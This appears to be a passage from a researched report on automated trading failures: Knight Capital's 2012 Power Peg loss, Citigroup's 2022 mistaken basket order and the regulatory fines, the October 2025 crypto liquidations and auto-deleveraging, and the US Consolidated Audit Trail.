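Knight traded both for customers and for itself, and accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault to SMARS, a high-speed program that routed orders to exchanges. SMARS took in a customer's order, called the parent, and sent out smaller child orders until it had filled the parent.

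SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, so nobody noticed that the function would now keep sending child orders indefinitely.

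In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would handle small investors' orders from 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which code handled an order. A new flag would probably have prevented the accident, because no order would have activated the old function.

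Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of them. An order with the flag set to "yes" now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

### The morning of 1 August 2012

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff. Customers' orders for early trading had triggered the emails, which mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had followed up the first emails would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before the market opened.

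When trading opened, the seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but did not pass this information to SMARS. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades a second.

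As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions but not the limits on them, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

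Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident and left the problem mainly to its technology team, which tried to repair SMARS while the system was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault, but here it left Power Peg active on all eight servers, and more customer orders triggered it.

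By the time SMARS stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The average loss was

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

or about $170,000 a second. Knight did not lose the money at an even rate, because the final loss depended on the prices at which it later got rid of the shares. But the average gives an idea of what a delay cost. At that rate, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

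Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading in 37 of the companies, whose share prices moved by more than 10%. The trades also affected other investors, giving some worse prices than they would otherwise have got and others better ones. Within days, Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO.

### The Market Access Rule

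Knight was already subject to a rule intended to prevent this kind of accident, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule was partly meant to end "naked" access, in which clients sent orders to an exchange under a broker's identity without passing any of the broker's checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) warned that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second could send $720 million of orders if nobody noticed for two minutes.

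The rule applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. It applies whether they trade for customers or with their own money. It also applies to brokers that run an alternative trading system and give access to traders who are not brokers. It does not cover brokers that reach the market only through another broker or that only settle trades.

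The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that the rule covers market makers' quotes but not ordinary futures, so it would not have applied to the E-mini sale of 6 May 2010 even if it had been in force. The SEC's staff also explain that a broker's checks must be automatic unless the whole trade is made manually, with no electronic system involved.

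These checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must generally control the checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Brokers choose their own limits but must be able to justify them.

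The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule in six ways.

| Requirement | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block mistaken orders | Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving SMARS, such as a comparison with the orders entering it |
| Block orders that exceed the firm's capital limit | No firm-wide limit could stop orders automatically |
| Keep a written description of the controls | The description was incomplete and partly wrong |
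| Maintain controls and procedures suited to the risks | Knight lacked adequate procedures for installing code, dealing with unused code and responding to incidents |
| Review the controls regularly | Reviewers did not adequately consider a fault inside SMARS |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | The certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight also broke short-selling rules, because it sold shares without first arranging to borrow them and marked the sales incorrectly.

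Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not catch the fault, which was inside SMARS. A separate control limited how far an order's price could be from the market price. It did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened and Knight intended them for the opening auction.

Knight's own reviews had missed these gaps. Its compliance department concluded in 2011 that the firm satisfied the rule, after listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a market-making desk accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce live quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added a checklist item, but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

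The certificate was supposed to make the chief executive accountable for the controls. Its wording about "processes" was a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. A report signed by eight senior employees contained a similar error. All of them believed that Knight complied, so correct wording would not have revealed the missing controls.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

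Firms still break the rule in similar ways. *Market Access Rule*, part of the 2026 oversight report by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, exclude some types of order from their checks or use outside vendors' controls without understanding them. It does not give the number of firms, so it does not show how common these failings are. The rule will probably survive the SEC's 2026 proposal to abolish Rule 611, because the proposal would make only conforming amendments to the Market Access Rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

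### Citigroup's mistaken order

Most of this account of the Citigroup error comes from detailed reports by two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA supervises firms' behaviour in markets, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. All times are London time.

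On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup to handle a sale of 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. To offset part of the bank's resulting risk, a trader planned first to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. One tool for building such a basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the sale directly into the order-entry system.

The system let traders enter the size of the basket either in dollars or in units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to roughly $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

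A second fault hid the mistake. The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader saw the 58 million they expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

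At 08:56 the system displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 warnings from hard blocks, which stop an order and which the trader cannot override. The rest came from soft blocks, which warn the trader but let them continue. The most useful warning should have been the soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million. But the missing data affected that one too, and its message, at the bottom of the list, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" was the system's term for the total value of a basket.

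The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without reading the whole list of 711 warnings, which would have taken almost 12 minutes at one a second. The hard blocks still removed 58 of the 349 share orders. A final confirmation box then showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders began reaching the bank's execution system at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both boxes in 40 seconds at most.

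| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader confirms the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| The execution system rejects orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Orders start trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain free to trade until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

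Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled, about 24 times the intended amount but only 0.3% of the amount entered. The trader's choice of algorithm made a large difference, because it spread the sale over the rest of the day according to the usual trading volume at each time. It therefore did not sell faster when trading was heavy, as the E-mini program of 6 May 2010 had done.

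### The fall in share prices and the people monitoring the orders

Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Sweden's main index dropped 7.9% and Belgium's more than 5%, according to Mellor's *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* (2022). Prices largely recovered soon afterwards, but Citigroup lost $48 million. The timing and the affected countries leave little doubt that Citigroup's orders were a major cause of the fall, though the regulators write only that it "coincided" with them. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, saw no reason to cancel the trades, according to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022).

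Two of the bank's teams were supposed to notice such an error as it happened. The team that normally monitored internal desks' orders was on leave, so another desk had taken over at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the covering desk received 284 alerts from the monitoring system about unusually large orders, all linked to one trader. It did not act on them. It was busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling, and it called other desks and searched the news for the cause without realising it was a Citigroup order.

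The other team watched for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup said at the time that it had identified and corrected the error "within minutes". This was true, but the trader found it by chance, after opening a risk screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a $1.075 billion position that would gain from rising prices. Instead it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. The bank was selling about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so the three and a half minutes between opening the screen and cancelling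 the orders may have added about $350 million to the sales.

### The British and German fines

In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for agreeing to settle. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The German regulator BaFin fined Citigroup's German firm another €12,975,000 (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German firm had outsourced its monitoring to London but was still responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024).

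The two British fines came to £61.6 million, or about $78 million, which was more than the trading loss. The fines were for more than the typing error. The PRA's case covered four years, during which it had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks, and that mistaken orders could disrupt the market as a result. That November, a trader on the same type of desk closed a warning that turned out to matter, though the loss was small. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits.

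### Which controls would have prevented the losses

| | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A technician missed a server | A trader used the wrong box |
| Duration of the unwanted trading | About 45 minutes | 13 minutes 50 seconds |
| Unwanted positions | About $6.65 billion, bought and sold | $1.4 billion, sold |
| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Average loss per minute | About $10.2 million | About $3.5 million |
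| Warning before trading began | 97 emails | 711 messages and a final confirmation |

At Knight, a control inside SMARS that compared shares traded with shares ordered would have prevented almost all of the loss. If a customer had ordered 500 shares, SMARS would have stopped after trading 500. Power Peg had such a control until Knight moved the counter that tracked how many shares had been traded.

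A working financial limit would have been nearly as effective. Knight had set a limit of $2 million for the 33 Account but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading within seconds.

The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. A second technician would have had days to confirm that all eight servers had the new code, which would have been far easier than finding the fault during trading. A short program that compared the software on the servers could have made the same check.

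Citigroup needed a hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had not introduced it in London. The FCA concluded that this block would have stopped the entire order. A limit that already applied to orders bypassing the execution algorithms would also have done so, by blocking any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily trading. Citigroup added both controls in London eleven days after the error.

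The new basket limit would catch another $444 billion mistake but not every serious one. A trader who meant to sell $58 million could still enter $3.9 billion without reaching it, almost three times what Citigroup sold on 2 May. The bank reduced this risk by cutting the maximum for a single share order from $2 billion to $250 million and restoring a control that suspends trading in a share after a 5% price move. Staff had loosened that control to 15% in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since.

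A much lower basket limit would block legitimate business, since this desk was handling a client trade of more than $1 billion that morning. Large but plausible orders therefore need a person's judgement, and the problem is making sure that person really considers them.

### Why the human checks failed

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to react, and at Citigroup no order could leave until the trader clicked, so neither failure happened because a computer was too fast for human reactions.

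Knight's staff knew something was wrong but tried to find the cause before stopping the system. They could have disconnected SMARS without knowing anything about Power Peg, but that would also have stopped legitimate customer orders, and no one had told the technology team when to do so. The SEC found that the team needed clear guidance on this. A kill switch is of little use if staff believe they must understand the fault before using it, so a firm has to decide in advance who may use it and at what level of loss or unexplained trading.

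Citigroup's system, by contrast, required the trader to make a decision, but made it easy to continue without thinking. It mixed hard and soft warnings in one list, did not put the most serious first, and let the trader override hundreds with a single click. Frequent false alarms make people more likely to click through warnings without reading them. Suppose a trader sees ten warnings on each of 250 trading days a year and makes one serious mistake in four years. Only one of those 10,000 warnings matters, and the trader has learned from thousands of others that clicking through is safe.

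A clearer screen would have helped, but probably not enough. The trader accepted the final confirmation even though it was short and gave the correct value of the remaining orders. Someone who has just entered an order expects it to be right, so asking that person to confirm it is a weak check.

FINRA recommends that staff write down their reasons for releasing an order after a soft block, and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. At Citigroup, having to explain a $196 billion sale in writing would very likely have exposed the error. A later review would not have stopped the order, though it might have revealed the habit of clicking through soft blocks. FINRA also recommends having substitute data ready for missing prices. A safer system would block any basket whose value it could not calculate.

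Automatic controls can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check that duplicated another, and a software bug disabled several others with it, including the one that caught repeated orders. That May, the bank's system began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed abnormal behaviour at 14:27. Citigroup stopped the orders by 14:45, after its system had generated 1,066,493 of them, about half an hour's worth at that rate. The bank's monitoring teams had seen nothing because they relied on alerts from the control that the bug had disabled.

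British rules already required firms to test their trading systems, but an independent review after the 2022 error found that Citigroup had tested each system separately, without testing how orders passed from one to the next on their way to an exchange.

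## The cryptocurrency liquidations of 10 October 2025

Regulators could reconstruct the failures at Knight and Citigroup because both firms were licensed where they traded and had to hand over their records. Much cryptocurrency trading happens on exchanges legally based outside most of their customers' jurisdictions. On 10 October 2025, after a US tariff announcement, automatic systems on these exchanges closed a reported $19 billion of customers' positions, a record for one day.

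### Where the exchanges were based

Three exchanges accounted for most of the reported total.

| | Binance | Bybit | Hyperliquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal base | Cayman Islands holding company, with no declared headquarters at the time | British Virgin Islands company, run from Dubai | Cayman Islands foundation and a separate development company |
| Licences in October 2025 | Local companies in about 20 countries | United Arab Emirates, and Austria for its EU arm | None known |
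| Servers | Amazon's data centres in Tokyo, according to wide reporting | Amazon's data centres in Singapore | Computers run by separate operators, many reportedly in Tokyo |

The United States had the strongest legal right to see Binance's records. When Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking US money-laundering and sanctions laws, it agreed to give the Treasury access to its books, records and systems for five years through a monitor. But the monitor's job was to check for illegal payments, not to investigate market crashes. Regulators elsewhere could question the local company they had licensed, but that company often did not run the global order book. In December 2025, Abu Dhabi's financial regulator licensed three Binance companies to run the worldwide platform from January 2026.

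The location of the servers gives regulators limited power. Renting computers in Tokyo does not make an exchange a licensed Japanese firm. Investigators could instead approach the hosting company, Amazon, which a US court can order to produce data it stores abroad because it is American. But the exchange may have encrypted that data, and raw files are hard to interpret without help from the exchange's staff.

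Binance, Bybit and Hyperliquid match orders, control the collateral and write the rules themselves. Regulators therefore cannot block orders at a separate broker or exchange, as they could with a trading hub at sea.

### How an exchange closes a position

Most of the positions were perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Regular payments between traders keep the contract's price close to the cryptocurrency's. Buyers pay sellers when the contract costs more than the cryptocurrency, and sellers pay buyers when it costs less. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, puts 2024 trading in these contracts on centralised exchanges at nearly $58.5 trillion, over three times the trading in the cryptocurrencies themselves.

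Traders deposit only part of a position's value as collateral. Leverage is the size of the position divided by the deposit, and some exchanges allow up to 125. A trader who deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of bitcoin futures, at a price of $100,000 per bitcoin, has a leverage of ten.

| Bitcoin price | Fall | Loss | What is left of the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| $91,000 | 9% | $900 | $100 |
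| $90,000 | 10% | $1,000 | $0 |
| $88,000 | 12% | $1,200 | −$200 |

In this example, the exchange takes over at $91,000 and sells the position, which is called liquidation. If it sells at $90,000 or more, the deposit covers the loss. If the price drops too fast or there are too few buyers, it may get only $88,000, and somebody else has to cover the remaining $200 of the loss. At a leverage of 125, a fall of 0.8% uses up the whole deposit.

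Exchanges try to limit the damage from liquidation sales. For positions above about $100,000, Hyperliquid first sells only a fifth of the position. If it has to liquidate the same trader again within 30 seconds, it sells the entire position. A fund financed by users can take over positions whose collateral has fallen below two thirds of the required minimum.

Binance covers shortfalls from insurance funds, some of which several contracts share. According to Binance's *Introduction to Futures Insurance Funds*, if a fund is not enough, the exchange begins automatic deleveraging (ADL), the forced closing of profitable positions on the other side of the market. Suppose a second trader sold the same amount of futures at $100,000 and would make $1,200 at a price of $88,000. The exchange closes the two positions against each other at $90,000, the price at which the first trader's deposit ran out.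 The second trader makes $1,000, and the $200 they give up covers the shortfall.

Both exchanges rank the winners by profit and leverage and start at the top. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* publishes the score:

(current price / entry price) × (position size / account value)

A buyer whose contract has risen 20%, with a $12 million position and $2.5 million in the account, scores 1.2 × 4.8 = 5.76.

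### The timing and size of the liquidations

According to CoinGecko, a social media post by President Trump announcing a 100% tariff on all Chinese imports triggered the liquidations. He posted it late on a Friday afternoon in New York, before dawn on Saturday in East Asia, when fewer people were trading.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 20:50 | Prices start to fall sharply |
| 21:15 | Liquidations peak at $3.21 billion in one minute |
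| 21:16 to 21:27 | Hyperliquid closes about $2.1 billion of positions through ADL |
| 21:18 to 21:51 | Transfers between accounts slow down at Binance |
| 21:20 to 21:21 | Prices reach their lowest point |
| 21:36 to 22:16 | Three tokens that customers use as collateral collapse in price on Binance |

Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counted $9.9 billion of liquidations in all, $6.93 billion of them in the 40 minutes to 21:30. At the peak, forced sales outnumbered forced purchases 17 to 1.

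Amberdata's total is about half of the commonly cited $19 billion. It is even below the $10.31 billion that the data company CoinGlass reported for Hyperliquid alone, so the two companies must have covered different exchanges or counted differently. According to LongPort, CoinGlass reported $4.65 billion for Bybit and only $2.41 billion for Binance, although Binance is far larger than Hyperliquid. Binance's public feed showed at most one liquidation per contract per second, even if the exchange closed 100 positions in that contract in that second. The true total may therefore be well above $19 billion.

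These figures also measure the size of the positions, not the money lost. The trader in the example above adds about $9,000 to the total but loses at most the $1,000 deposit. On Hyperliquid, traders' visible losses came to about $1.23 billion, an eighth of the reported liquidations there.

The value of all open perpetual futures on major exchanges fell from $217 billion to $123 billion in a day, according to CryptoNewz's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto*. The $94 billion drop includes positions that traders closed by choice and the effect of lower prices, so it does not measure how much the exchanges liquidated.

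### Thin order books and broken hedges

Forced sales can trigger one another, as stop-loss orders do. If every dollar of forced sales leads to n dollars more, the total grows to

first sales / (1 − n)

With n at 0.5 the total is twice the first sales, and with n at 0.9 it is ten times as large. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the October cascade as "subcritical", meaning that n stayed below 1. Such a chain dies out unless new selling keeps feeding it. Of the seven cascades compared in the paper, five came after a common warning sign, a slower recovery of prices from small disturbances. The October cascade did not, so someone watching for that sign would have had no warning.

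A thin order book raises n because each sale moves the price further. The data company Kaiko reports in *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) that order books on several exchanges seemed empty for several minutes, and that most of the remaining buy orders were 4% or more below the market price. Kaiko attributes this to market makers withdrawing.

On Binance, sellers ended up trading with forgotten buy orders, some dating from 2019, at prices far below the market. US shares had traded against stub quotes in a similar way in May 2010.

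White writes in her newsletter that critics accused the market makers of a coordinated retreat, while others saw ordinary caution by firms with no duty to stay. The second explanation doesn't require coordination, and auto-deleveraging (ADL) gave the firms another reason to leave. A market maker might own bitcoin on one exchange and sell the same amount of futures on another, so that it doesn't lose money overall when the price falls. If the second exchange closes the futures through ADL, the firm still owns the bitcoin and loses money as the price keeps falling. In a report covered by The Defiant's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct 10 Crash*, the exchange BitMEX blamed this effect for heavy losses among market makers. BitMEX competes with the exchanges it criticised, but the effect follows directly from how ADL works.

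Three months after the liquidations, buy and sell orders were still 40% below their 1 October peak, according to Amberdata's *The Liquidity That Vanished*.

### High-frequency trading and other automation

The market makers' quoting and the arbitrage between exchanges were probably high-frequency trading, since both depend on reacting faster than others. The liquidation systems, collateral pricing and deleveraging were not, because they applied the exchanges' own rules to customers' accounts and did not compete for speed. Hyperliquid's deleveraging came in 16 waves, more than five seconds apart.

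A customer had about 25 minutes between the first sharp fall and the peak, enough time for an attentive person to add collateral or close a position. But a customer who was asleep, or whose money was on another exchange, depended entirely on rules chosen in advance. Once the price crossed the limit, no staff member reviewed the sale.

Crypto exchanges have no shared circuit breaker like the one that pauses the whole US stock market. If one exchange stopped trading on its own, its customers would be unable to close their positions there while prices kept moving elsewhere.

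### Binance's collateral prices and outages

Binance let customers use several tokens as collateral and valued them at prices from its own order books. One of these tokens was USDe, which its issuer, Ethena, designed to stay at $1. It dropped to $0.65 on Binance while trading at $0.99 on two blockchain exchanges, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*.

A wrong collateral price could cause an exchange to liquidate a position that had enough collateral. Suppose a trader backed a $100,000 position with 10,000 USDe and had lost $6,000 on it. With USDe priced at $0.99, the trader would have $3,900 left, but at $0.65 only $500. An exchange that required at least 1% of the position, or $1,000, would liquidate it at the lower price.

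Two tokens that represent ether and solana locked up to earn rewards fell even further. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* recorded a low of about $431 for the ether token, although ether itself never fell below $3,435. Days earlier, Binance had announced it would start valuing these two tokens by the assets behind them.

Binance denied that the collapse of the tokens had caused the crash. According to its account in Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), the market reached its lowest point about 15 minutes before the worst token prices. MEXC reported that Binance later said about 75% of the day's liquidations had happened before 21:36. Amberdata's independent count supports this, with 79% of its total before 21:30. The bad token prices therefore came too late to start the crash, but they caused further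 liquidations.

The outages are harder to assess. Binance says that its matching engines and the connections for trading programs worked normally. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly called the exchange "extremely unstable" and said that market makers could not move their holdings, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. Both could be partly right, because a trader may be able to send orders but not move money between accounts. Binance admits that such transfers slowed for 33 minutes, starting just before prices reached their low, and that some customers could not add collateral in time. Congestion on the Ethereum blockchain also slowed transfers between exchanges, which kept arbitrageurs from closing the price gaps between them.

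### What outsiders could see

Hyperliquid records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can examine them account by account. Researchers needed confidential data from a regulator to study the crash of May 2010 in this way. Chitra counted 34,983 auto-deleveraging (ADL) trades involving 19,337 accounts. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) shows the waves moving from smaller tokens such as HYPE and FARTCOIN to ether, solana and bitcoin within five minutes.

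Chitra, of the crypto risk company Gauntlet, used the same records to test whether Hyperliquid took too much from its winning traders. He estimates that it removed $60.1 million of profits when $15.1 million would have been enough. In *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rules and found that the best would have cut the excess to about $3 million. These calculations assume that prices would have moved the same way under a different rule. With less deleveraging, Hyperliquid might have had to sell more positions into a falling market, so the real saving is uncertain.

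Hyperliquid's public record shows accounts but not who owns them or what trades the owners made elsewhere. It also does not include the exchange's code. OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* describes how security researchers had to work out the liquidation logic from the compiled program that Hyperliquid's operators run.

Binance publishes prices, trades and total open positions but not individual accounts. It also no longer offers historical files of individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) infers forced sales from other data. Chitra suggests that Binance overused ADL more than Hyperliquid did, but nobody outside Binance can check this.

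### Compensation, changes and regulators

Binance paid about $283 million within a day or so, mainly to customers who had used the three tokens as collateral and suffered losses between 21:36 and 22:16, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). The Block reported that Binance paid these customers the difference between the price at which it had liquidated them and the market price at midnight UTC. A customer whose 10,000 USDe was valued at $0.65 would receive about $3,500 if the token was back at $1 by then. Customers whom Binance had liquidated earlier, because of the general fall in prices, did not qualify under this scheme.

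The total compensation on offer later reached about $600 million, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Binance decided who qualified and how to calculate the losses. AMBCrypto reported that Binance says it now compares prices across more exchanges, has improved its circuit breakers and tests its systems under heavier loads, but outsiders cannot check most of these claims until the next crash.

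Hyperliquid may have lost business because of the deleveraging. At the end of November 2025, the value of open positions there was still nearly 50% lower than before the liquidations, while the value on Binance had recovered. Some traders blamed the deleveraging, although Hyperliquid was also facing new competitors.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published an investigation of the crash. US regulators reporting on the May 2010 crash could use records that exchanges had to give them. An equivalent report on the October 2025 crash would need account data from exchanges in several jurisdictions and the identities of traders whose names Hyperliquid never asked for.

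## US attempts to record every order and inspect trading code

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the prices of US Treasury securities rose and fell sharply within 12 minutes. Staff at five US agencies studied records that identified the firms trading and still found no single cause. The SEC had already ordered the exchanges to build a database of every order in US shares and options. In 2015 the CFTC went further and proposed letting its staff inspect the code of trading programs, but it has since dropped the plan. The database now exists, though the SEC wants to take it over.

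### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

A bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, falls when the price rises. Weak retail sales figures had pushed yields down at 8:30 a.m. Then, with no apparent news, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.16 percentage points between 9:33 and 9:39 and nearly returned to its starting point by 9:45, according to *Joint Staff Report*, a set of slides by Carpenter, Chaboud and other officials from the agencies. A move of that size changes the price of a ten-year bond by about 1.4%.

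That would be an ordinary day for many shares, but lenders and investors around the world use Treasury yields as a benchmark. Over the whole day the yield ranged over 0.37 percentage points. The *Joint Staff Report* (2015) by the U.S. Department of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC found only three wider daily ranges since 1998, all after major policy announcements.

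The staff had records of futures trading from CME and of bond trading from BrokerTec and eSpeed, two electronic platforms where dealers and fast trading firms trade with one another. The staff had no data on dealers' trades with customers such as pension funds, so they could not trace a dealer's purchase back to a customer's order.

Principal trading firms, which trade their own money with automated and usually very fast strategies, accounted for more than half of the volume that day. This was close to normal, but their share rose significantly during the 12 minutes. The total share of automated trading was probably higher, because bank dealers also use fast programs. In the bond market, the ten most active of these firms did over 90% of the group's trading.

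The order book had thinned in the hour before the move. During the move, the banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and at times offered almost nothing for sale. The principal trading firms kept that gap narrow but offered smaller quantities, which accounted for most of the thinning. They also did most of the aggressive buying as prices rose and the aggressive selling as prices fell. No large order or change in positions explained the reversal. A wave of cancellations had slowed CME's processing just before 9:33, and firms traded with themselves unusually often, but the staff could not tell whether either had contributed.

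The findings were preliminary, and the missing customer trades may have mattered. But even with complete records of trades and orders, the staff could have seen only that a firm halved its quotes at 9:34. They would have needed the firm's explanation or its trading code to learn why.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. *Government in the Dark*, an article by SIFMA, the main trade group for US brokers, gives the crash of 6 May that year as the reason for the system. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024.

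The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes what the consolidated audit trail records. Brokers and exchanges must report when each order began, where they sent it, and every change, cancellation and trade. This applies to all orders in US-listed shares and options, and in shares that trade outside the exchanges. The older system for requesting data from brokers, known as electronic blue sheets, covers only completed trades, so it is of little use against spoofing.

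An investigator follows an order from firm to firm through identifiers that each sender and receiver both report. Suppose a fund wants to buy 1,000 shares:

| Event | Reported by | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's order for 1,000 shares reaches broker A | Broker A | A1 |
| Broker A sends 600 to exchange X and 400 to broker B | Broker A | A1 leads to X7 and B3 |
| Exchange X fills the 600 | Exchange X | X7 |
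| Broker B sends its 400 to exchange Y | Broker B | B3 leads to Y9 |
| Exchange Y fills 150, and broker B cancels the other 250 | Exchange Y and broker B | Y9 |

FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, links these reports and gives the chain one number. Someone who starts with a suspicious cancellation on exchange Y can then work back to the fund. A coded customer number also links the orders the fund places through different brokers. This would expose a trader who places large misleading orders through one broker and trades through another. The code works less well for foreign customers, who may have several codes because they gave different brokers different identity documents.

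The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 610 billion per trading day, more than ten times as many. Options account for much of the growth. The median number of options quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

Brokers and exchanges have until 8 a.m. the next day to report to the CAT. Regulators get the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day after the trade, and the corrected, linked version by 8 a.m. on the sixth. The CAT is therefore a tool for investigation and could not have helped anyone stop Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trading.

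The CAT also leaves out futures, Treasury securities, corporate bonds and cryptocurrencies. The crash that prompted the system began in E-mini futures, so an investigator of a similar crash would find the share orders in the CAT but would have to get the futures orders from CME and match the two. The Treasury market events of October 2014 would not appear in it. FINRA has collected reports of its members' Treasury trades since July 2017, but not of their orders.

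To save money, the SEC also agreed in 2026 to let the exchanges delete CAT data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. The US authorities charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the crash of May 2010. If a case involving shares took that long to surface, the CAT might no longer hold the orders.

### Why small clock errors matter

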